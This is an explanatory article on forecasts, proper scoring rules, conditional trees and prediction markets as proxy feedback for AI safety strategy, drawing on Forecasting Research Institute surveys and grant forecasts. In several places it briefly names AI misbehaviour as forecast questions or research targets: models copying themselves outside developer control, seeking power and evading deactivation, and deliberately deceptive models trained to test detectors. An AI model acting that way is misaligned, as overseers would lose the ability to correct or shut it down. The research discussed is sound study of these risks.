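# Forecasts and prediction markets as substitute feedback for AI safety strategy

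## Why AI safety work lacks feedback, and how a forecast could supply it

AI safety strategy is the choice of which research, policies and grants to pursue in order to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Research groups, AI companies, governments and philanthropic foundations mostly make these choices years before anyone could see whether they chose well. Some people in these organizations propose using forecasts as feedback in the meantime. Forecasts are probabilities that skilled people or betting markets assign to future events. A forecast is available now and can change when someone publishes a test result or adopts a safeguard, so it would serve as a proxy for an outcome that people cannot yet observe.

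### The missing feedback

Most fields that manage danger learn from accidents. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that this fails for risks that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently cut its potential. People learned to cope with floods, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, but after an extinction nobody is left to apply the lesson. Most of the serious risks also have no precedent. Asteroids are a partial exception, because smaller impacts have happened and help scientists estimate the chance of a large one.

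Years without a catastrophe carry little information either. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay, works through the arithmetic using the example of weapons deliveries to Ukraine. Suppose an alarming theory gives a 2% chance that each new type of weapon provokes Russia into using a nuclear bomb, a reassuring theory gives 0%, and an observer starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. Three deliveries then pass without a bomb. The probability of that was about 94% (0.98³) under the alarming theory and 100% under the reassuring one, so the observer's confidence in the alarming theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If the alarming theory instead gave a 2% chance of disaster for each year of AI development, ten years without a disaster would lower that confidence only to about 45%.

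*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a pessimistic theory of AI and an optimistic one may both predict a calm record right up to the catastrophe, in which case the record is not evidence for either. Dramatic news may not bring the two camps closer together. When a new model finds many unknown security holes, pessimists may conclude that AI abilities are outrunning human control, while optimists welcome a warning that will prompt regulators to act. The argument applies only where the rival theories make the same predictions about the near future, and the post suggests looking for places where they differ. The camps would agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which direction each would revise its view on seeing it.

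Another problem is that reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would not show which safety projects helped. Thousands of projects will have influenced the same history, and nobody can rerun it with a single project removed. The good outcome could mean that safeguards prevented a catastrophe, or that the world was never in much danger.

People who work on AI safety get feedback on their immediate tasks. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described many projects with clear goals. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive, then check whether a detection method catches it. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, was much less sure that such successes improve the long-run future. A method for detecting deception could create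 a false sense of security, draw effort away from a better approach, or help a group seize power with AI it can rely on. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, guessed that this kind of work is about 60% likely to help rather than harm over the next few decades, if it has any effect at all. Karnofsky found that more reasonable for a limited horizon, but for the very long run he put the odds closer to even than 51 to 49. Both estimates are impressions, not based on data. He also agreed that doubling the whole field's effort would probably have better odds than one person's project, since some individual mistakes would cancel out.

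*Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, a June 2026 post, uses the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and funding but does no good, without the people running it noticing. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another 2026 post, describes two ways this could happen. An AI company might have done the same work a few months later for commercial reasons, in which case the outside funding achieved very little. Or the work might prevent small, visible incidents that would have alarmed governments into acting, leaving long-run risk unchanged. The post presents this as a simplified model, and the size of either effect is a guess. Still, a safety team could meet every target it set itself even if both effects applied to its work.

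### Forecasts, scores and prices

A forecast can be checked once its question is written precisely. A forecasting question consists of an event, a deadline and rules for deciding whether the event occurred. One example is "Will a leading AI company report, before 2029, that one of its models copied itself to a computer outside the company's control?" A question resolves when it gets its official answer under its rules. Until then, forecasters can revise their probabilities as news arrives.

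After a question resolves, an organiser can score the forecasts, but some formulas reward forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for stating 30%, but only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 for stating 0%.

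A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define it as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their real probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. Someone who believes p and states q can expect a score of

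p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on what the forecaster believes. The penalty for misreporting is (p − q)², which is zero only when q equals p. Our forecaster, who believes the probability is 30%, expects a score of 0.21 from stating 30% and 0.25 from stating 10%. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) identifies this incentive to reveal true beliefs as the central reason for using such rules in fields like meteorology and prediction markets.

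A single score is weak evidence of skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. An organiser has to average scores over many questions, and rare events require the most questions. A forecaster who says 1% when the real chance is 2% understates the risk by half, but this worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

A prediction market produces probabilities through trading. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it costs 30 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, while one who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and observers can read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. That reading assumes that winners get paid. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there is no chance of getting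 paid whether one wins or loses. Scoring forecasts of extinction has the same problem, because nobody would survive to calculate the Brier score.

So the methods work best on questions that are only indirectly related to the one that matters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored exactly but may have little bearing on the catastrophe, while the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve. A short-term question can therefore serve as feedback only if there is a link between it and the long-term question.

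### From a near question to a distant one

Elementary probability provides the form of that link. Let U be the event in the ultimate question, the long-run question one cares about, such as whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Let C be the event in an indicator question, which resolves earlier and whose answer should change one's forecast on U. The question about a model copying itself could serve. Extinction can come about with C or without it, so

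P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not C)P(U|not C)

P(U|C) is a conditional forecast, the probability of U given that C happens. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster gives C a 20% chance and puts the chance of extinction (U) at 10% if C happens and 2.5% if it does not. Then P(U) = 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 4%.

When the indicator resolves, this forecaster will either rise 6 percentage points to 10%, with probability 0.20, or fall 1.5 points to 2.5%, with probability 0.80. The average move is 0.20 × 6 − 0.80 × 1.5 = 0. It would be zero with any other numbers too, because the average future forecast is P(C)P(U|C) + P(not C)P(U|not C), which by the identity equals P(U), the forecast today. A coherent forecaster is one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who moves to P(U|C) on learning that C happened. Such a forecaster's expected update on any new information is zero, so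 anyone who expects next year's evidence to raise their forecast on average should raise it now.

In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith applied the rule to AI risk. He had noticed that many people grew more worried each time a better model came out, even though some of them, himself included, had expected models to improve. A coherent forecaster cannot expect this pattern in advance. Since a probability never falls below zero, someone at 1% today can give at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. A forecaster can still expect a small rise to be likely, if a less likely but larger fall balances it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that developers will build human-level AI by some date, and sees a 5% risk of catastrophe if they do and none if they do not. The forecast starts at 4.5%, with a 90% chance of rising to 5% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero,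 so the average expected change is zero.

An indicator can be useful even when its expected update is zero, because the forecast may still move a lot in either direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. They prove that a coherent forecaster's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in this uncertainty. In the example above, the expected squared movement is 0.20 × 0.06² + 0.80 × 0.015² = 0.0009. Uncertainty starts at 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 and falls by the same amount, on average, to 0.0375. The indicator would therefore remove only about 2% of the initial uncertainty about extinction, even though the event would make headlines around the world and one answer leaves the forecast four times as high as the other.

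The same relation gives a test of how people update. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than coherent updating would produce. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Both datasets cover events that resolved within a few years at most. Passing the test also shows only that someone updates consistently, and a person with a badly mistaken view of AI could do that too.

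### Learning about a risk and reducing it

A forecast of catastrophe can fall because new evidence arrives or because someone reduces the risk, and discussions of AI safety often confuse the two. Suppose a company tests whether its models hide their abilities, finds no sign that they do, and forecasters lower P(U) from 4% to 2.5%. The test did not reduce the risk; it showed that the company was probably already in the safer of two possible situations. Before the test, forecasters should have expected no change in P(U) on average, because a bad result would have raised it. By contrast, a safeguard that would prevent a quarter of the possible catastrophes lowers P(U) from 4% to 3%, with no possible bad result to offset the reduction.

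A forecast may barely change when a company announces a safeguard, even if the safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 3%. If forecasters were already 90% sure that the company would adopt it, their forecast before the announcement was 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% = 3.1%. The announcement then lowers the forecast by only 0.1 percentage points, although the safeguard's causal effect is a full point. Estimating that effect requires comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without the safeguard. Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters for both probabilities, assuming the policy takes effect immediately, and subtracting one from the other. Only one of the two cases will happen, and they concede that such claims "can never be objectively resolved".

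Learning can still reduce risk if someone acts on it. For example, a company that gets a bad test result may lower the risk by delaying a release. This is the main reason to want forecasts that respond to evidence.

### The proposals and the doubt

Supporters of indicator questions want forecasters to predict events that resolve within a few years, and to link them to long-run risk through branching sets of questions called conditional trees. Some funders and researchers would ask experts directly how much a safeguard or grant changes the probability of catastrophe. Under futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, voters would choose goals, and policies would be chosen using decision markets that price the expected outcome under each option. Advocates of delayed payment would reward work after its value becomes clearer, sometimes by buying impact certificates, which are tradable claims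 to credit for the work.

Sceptics answer that each of these schemes still rests on a judgement that nobody can check in time, whether that is how relevant an indicator is, how large a shift is, what a price means or how wisely a later judge will decide. The dispute is over whether such proxies teach people anything about how to lower the risk, or only replace one uncertainty with another.

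## The case for short-term questions linked to long-run risk

Forecasters have put far more work into predicting events than into choosing which events to predict. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), working with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), try to correct this for AI risk. They find out which events would change the minds of people who have thought hard about AI risk, then measure how much the same events would move other forecasters. A government or funder could then watch a short list of events over the next few years, and forecasters would already have said how each one would change their views.

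### From an interview to a question

A conditional tree is a diagram linking near-term events to a long-run outcome. Each branch shows the probability a forecaster would give the outcome if events went that way. To build such trees, the FRI team interviewed 24 people between May 2022 and October 2023. Of these, 21 were experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and 3 were superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on questions that resolved within a few years.

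Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked the expert for a probability on the ultimate question, whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the expert's own judgment, although experts still leaned towards dramatic events with low odds. The expert picked the best event, or a combination, and said how likely extinction would be if it happened. They repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

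Most of the experts' answers were too vague to resolve, so a separate team rewrote them. One expert had proposed the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category Carlsmith had defined. The team turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say, by 2030, that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. Anyone can check the answer, but it depends on one person's opinion. Another question was about a "warning shot", an incident that alerts people to a larger danger. It resolves positively if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several listed things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The team also adjusted thresholds where one answer looked almost certain, because people learn little from an answer they already expect.

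This work produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The FRI team used these quick forecasts to narrow the list, then asked the same eight people to spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question. The forecasters did not have to estimate the chance of extinction if the event did not happen, because the identity in the previous section gives it from their other answers. That chance comes out negative if P(C)P(U|C) is larger than P(U), and the survey software asked people to revise such answers. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this mistake at first. For example, someone might put the overall chance of extinction at 1% while giving a 20% chance to an event that would raise it to 10%, which implies an overall chance of at least 2%.

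### How much an answer would reveal

The FRI team ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to move their forecast on the ultimate question. They measured each move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a forecast that moves from p to q on a yes-or-no question, it is

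D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

This is also how much a forecaster can expect their logarithmic score on U to improve after learning the answer. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

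A forecaster who is nearly certain that AI will not cause extinction has little left to learn, so their VOI is low for every question. To compare people, the FRI team divided VOI by the most that any question could offer, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. That maximum is the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] log[1 − P(U)]

The ratio, "percentage of maximum VOI", is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

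In the earlier example of a model copying itself to an outside computer, an event with a 20% chance would raise the forecast of extinction from 4% to 10%, and its absence would lower it to 2.5%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.0335 for a positive answer and 0.0034 for a negative one, so

VOI = 0.20 × 0.0335 + 0.80 × 0.0034 = 0.0094

The entropy of a 4% forecast is 0.168, so the indicator is worth 5.6% of the maximum. Measured by squared changes, as in the previous section, it removed only about 2% of the uncertainty. The figures differ because logarithms give more weight to proportional changes at low probabilities. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a companion FRI study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defends the use of logarithms by arguing that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

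Neither version measures how useful an answer is to someone making a decision. In decision analysis, "value of information" usually means the expected gain from choosing better, but FRI's measure covers only the change in belief. Suppose a company would delay a release if its forecast of extinction rose above 8%. In the example, there is a 20% chance that the indicator will lead to a delay. If the company's threshold were 12%, neither answer would change its plans, but the VOI would be the same.

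### What the 2024 study found

Eight superforecasters and eleven experts rated the questions in the main survey. The superforecasters were sceptical about the risk and put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, while the experts averaged about 17%. Each expert rated a random selection of three or six questions, so only four to six experts rated any one question. The table gives the average percentage of maximum VOI for some of the questions.

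| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
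| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Investment in AI is high, but alignment looks very hard and gets too little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably pursuing the goals people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superhuman AI (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
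| A machine matches human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The main result comes from superforecasters, who rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few ratings the difference was not statistically significant.

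The platform questions were easy to beat, because people who post on forecasting platforms are mostly not looking for signs of extinction risk. Popular questions about AI movies and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. Most of the interview questions had also passed a screening round and the platform questions had not, although that round predicted the later ratings poorly. The interview questions' advantage may not hold for people who are worried about AI. The experts rated only two platform questions, and they ranked the one about human-level intelligence third of the 13 questions they saw.

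Even the best questions would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The superforecasters expected the answer to their top question to remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, and that question may not resolve until 2050. They expected the best question resolving by 2030 to remove less than 4%. The self-copying example, at 5.6%, would therefore have ranked near the top of the study's questions.

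The two highest averages each depend heavily on one person. One superforecaster gave the question about AI cutting people off from money and voting only a 0.5% chance of resolving positively, but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Half of this person's total risk came from futures in which the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), so the question scored 25% of the maximum. The same answers would have scored about 5% if measured by squared changes. The other seven superforecasters' scores on this question averaged roughly 0.5% of the maximum, still slightly above the best platform question. McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme rating because an outlier in so small a group may represent a real faction.

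The ratings of the 2030 questions were also unstable. Superforecasters' one-minute ratings barely correlated (0.03) with their own ratings two months later, after more thought. Everyone scored the question about deep learning revenue at zero in the quick round, but it ranked second in the longer one. The person behind the 25% rating had earlier given answers that worked out to 1.8%. Ratings of questions with later deadlines were steadier overall, again largely because of one outlier. Within each group, no two questions had average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount. The study gives some support to the claim that questions from interviews are better than popular ones, but the order of questions within the table could easily change in a larger sample.

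The experts found questions with deadlines in 2050 or 2070 far more informative than those resolving by 2030 (an average of 5.9% of the maximum versus 0.63%, p = .043). The superforecasters saw little difference between early and late questions. If the experts are right, much of the evidence that would settle their worries will arrive too late to guide work this decade.

Several events together could be more informative than any one alone. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four top-rated questions. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%, which would rise nearly elevenfold if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The average had been about 0.25% in the earlier survey, and most of the increase came from two people who had roughly quadrupled their forecasts before any of the questions resolved.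 They may have changed their minds because of news in the intervening months or while working through the combinations.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the scores as a demonstration of the method and warn against relying on them. They cite the small sample and the difficulty of the task, which involved tiny probabilities, horizons of many decades and conditional forecasts, whose accuracy researchers have hardly tested. All of the experts were worried about AI and none of the superforecasters were, so it is unclear whether the groups differed because of their views on the risk or their training. The process was also expensive, and experts were much keener to be interviewed than to spend hours rating questions. To save the experts time, the team first asked colleagues who knew them well to guess which questions they would find informative. For the 2030 questions, these guesses were strongly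 negatively correlated with the experts' own ratings. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts.

### A test that both camps would accept

An indicator can also help settle a disagreement if both sides expect the answer to bring them closer. FRI looked for such indicators in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The ultimate question, slightly broader than the one in the interviews, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

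The participants read background material, debated on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before suggesting possible tests. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the researchers turned roughly 11 of the most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, for a total of 33. They also chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each.

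The eight weeks of debate hardly changed the disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited growing attention to AI policy as the reason. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

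Different events would change the two groups' estimates of the risk. Apart from one question with a 2070 deadline, the question that would most change the concerned group's estimates was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if they did and rise to about 32% if they did not. The group's median would be 40% if there were a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year, and 19% otherwise. For the sceptics, the most influential question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The second was whether a panel of superforecasters would expect someone to develop a technology capable of wiping out humanity.

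So each camp would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would assume their peers had seen surprising new evidence. That assumption is sensible as long as some of those peers are following events directly. If most of them are waiting for one another to change their minds, participants will learn little about AI from the question.

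Some widely discussed events would not change the median person's forecast in either camp, including average US economic growth of at least 4% a year until 2030 and a US law requiring companies to test AI systems before release. The median concerned participant thought such a law 80% likely, and put the chance of catastrophe at 21% with or without it. Participants may still have thought testing useful, because a government might pass the law in response to more alarming AI, and most of them seem to have taken such clues into account. The wording of a question mattered too. Both groups cared whether AI systems would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this behaviour scored zero, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

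The best question the project found for narrowing the gap was a related one about whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a test environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's forecast of long-run risk tenfold, to 1%, while a negative answer would slightly lower the concerned group's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect on a typical pair, one from each camp, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, the pair could expect the answer to reduce the gap to 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

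The same study gives a hypothetical example of a decisive question. Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that it is about 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so in 2030 they will agree almost completely. The real participants differed mainly over later events, so nothing that happens before 2030 can do much to settle their disagreement. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

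*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) suggests that large disagreements may rarely come down to a single near-term question, because people who had found one would probably disagree less already, and it invites readers to propose better questions. How far the groups disagree also depends on the choice of ultimate question. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he shared the concerned group's general level of worry but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. When the researchers asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

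The best questions were more informative for individual participants than for the camps as a whole. The median concerned participant's most informative question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%. A concerned participant at 25% would get about 5.3% from a question about an event that has a 20% chance of happening, and that would lower their forecast to 6% if it happened and raise it to 30% if it didn't. These figures are probably too high, because they use each person's highest score out of more than thirty, and some high scores will be errors.

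An alarming event can also score low on VOI because it is unlikely. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance, so the event scored almost nothing. Someone designing a warning system would still want to include it, and Rosenberg and colleagues report such "red flags" separately.

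The concerned group's forecasts conflicted on whether these incidents would signal a higher or lower risk of catastrophe. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median risk was 37% if the incidents happened and 23% if they didn't. In the longer forecasts, it was 17% and 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader who asked about warning shots that many concerned participants expected deadly incidents to push governments to act. But experts in the interview study, many of whom were the same people, had on average nearly doubled their forecasts for the warning shot about money and voting. Society might respond less forcefully to that kind of harm, or the difference might come from having so few forecasters. People can't use an event to judge whether their strategy is working until they agree on whether the event is good or bad news.

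### Public forecasts and machine-written questions

The questions have since moved from small surveys to a public platform. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that opened in August 2024, includes the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs, in which people forecast extinction both if an indicator event happens and if it does not. More forecasters would help with the tiny samples, although the FRI team suspected that such long and technical questions would be less fun to answer and might attract fewer people. Metaculus can score forecasts on the indicators from 2030 onwards, but it cannot score the links to extinction before the series ends in 2100.

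Others have adapted the method to let people build their own trees. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post by a Metaculus employee about joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, argues that a shared list of questions can hide the reasons for a disagreement. One person may see a single issue, such as whether institutions are competent, where another sees several unrelated ones. The post suggests that each person forecast on the other's tree. The post also treats inconsistent answers differently from FRI. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and then gives conditional forecasts that imply 13%. FRI's survey would ask for a revision if the numbers broke the rules of probability. The post treats the change as information, because thinking about the event has changed the person's view.

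Language models could reduce the work of finding questions, which McCaslin and colleagues name as the method's main drawback. Agrawal and her co-author tried this at Manifest, a 2023 forecasting conference, using a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained to write indicator questions. They gave the audience hard long-range questions, such as what percentage of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Half the audience wrote indicator questions. The other half, who didn't know which indicators came from the model, made forecasts that the organisers used to calculate VOI. The model's questions scored higher on average than the human-written ones. The test was very small and used a model far weaker than those of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what a current model could do. The scores also came from the forecasters' own expectations, so a question that only sounded important would have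 scored as well as one that was.

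## The case for judging safeguards and grants by how far they shift a forecast

A government can learn from the answer to an indicator question that AI is becoming more dangerous, but not which response would help. To compare responses, some forecasters and funders estimate a safeguard's benefit by subtracting the chance of harm with the safeguard from the chance without it.

A grant usually aims at a success, such as a new law, so a funder subtracts the chance of success without the grant from the chance with it. Dividing the difference by the grant's cost lets the funder compare very different projects. In a made-up example, a $2 million project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 4% to 3.99%, and a $500,000 project lowers it from 4% to 3.995%. The cheaper project reduces the risk half as much for a quarter of the money, so a funder who believed these figures would support it first.

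Nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 3.995% one, so some forecasters ask only about safeguards large enough to change the risk noticeably. Others replace the question about catastrophe with one about a nearer event that a single grant could plausibly affect.

### Safeguards against biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied large safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Each participant estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, first assuming that language models had gained certain abilities, and then assuming also that governments and companies had responded.

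The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge. Several other AI abilities raised the forecast by about as much. The generalists gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory task, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard in place. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

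In that scenario the safeguards lower the annual risk by 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points, which is about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. A government could compare that figure with the cost of screening, which it could not do with a list of warning signs.

The figure is rougher than it looks because it subtracts one group median from another, and the result need not match the difference a typical expert had in mind. The 0.4% forecast also covers both kinds of safeguard together, so it can't be used to tell how much each contributes. A 2028 without the event would hardly test the figure, because in the scenario the experts considered, such a year would be 98.75% likely without the safeguards and 99.6% likely with them.

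Most participants thought no AI model would match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in its summary of the study that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, and that models had probably reached another of the listed abilities.

The 1.5% forecast assumed that a model would pass the virology test by early 2026. To be consistent, someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk after a pass at 1.5% must think a pass is at most 20% likely (0.3 ÷ 1.5). This bound is only approximate because the medians come from a group, but it suggests that the experts' low baseline of 0.3% depended on expecting slow progress in AI. An expert who held both views should have moved to about 1.5% on learning that a model had passed.

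Supporters can fairly say that the experts' conditional forecasts were ready when the result arrived, so nobody had to convene a new panel to interpret it. But experts who misjudged the pace of AI by five years or more may also have misjudged how much danger a high test score brings. A virology test score is also a proxy for what somebody could do with the model in a laboratory.

### What a donation would change

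A single grant is too small to noticeably change a forecast of an epidemic or an extinction. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (August 2026), FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, instead forecast whether individual proposals would succeed. Its staff searched funding sites for open AI safety proposals and kept 18, which sought between $50,000 and $2.9 million. For each proposal, the tool forecast the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the missing money, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57.

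FutureSearch defined success as uptake because impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it. A project would succeed if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a publicly documented action that required significant resources and relied on the project's new work. Staff then wrote a specific version of this test for each proposal. For example, Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, would succeed if two leading AI companies or government institutes documented using its tools in official evaluations. The table shows six of the proposals.

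| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full request | Gain in points | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US, or from the European Parliament, sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Token taxes | An official government document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
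| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or formally cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Transluce | Two companies or institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

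This method improves on asking only whether a project will succeed, because the forecast with no donation allows for other funders stepping in. The Tarbell Center, for example, has the second-highest chance of success of the 18 proposals if it gets its full request. But it would probably succeed without this donor, so the donation adds only 3 points, which ties for the smallest gain.

FutureSearch lists the proposals by gain, which puts ControlAI, a campaign group, first. It gains 31 points for $1 million, or 3.1 points per $100,000. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, gains 10 points for $50,000, or 20 points per $100,000. Ranking by gain per dollar would move the camp from joint twelfth to first and ControlAI from first to sixth.

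Neither ranking shows which donation would do more for safety, because each proposal is scored on a different outcome. A point for ControlAI is an extra 1% chance of reaching 250 signatures, and a point for the camp is an extra 1% chance that others adopt two pieces of research. ControlAI would still be the better buy for a donor who valued reaching 250 signatures more than about six and a half times as much as the adoption of that research (20 ÷ 3.1). The forecasts do not measure the relative value of these outcomes, and FutureSearch warns readers not to take the order as a ranking of merit.

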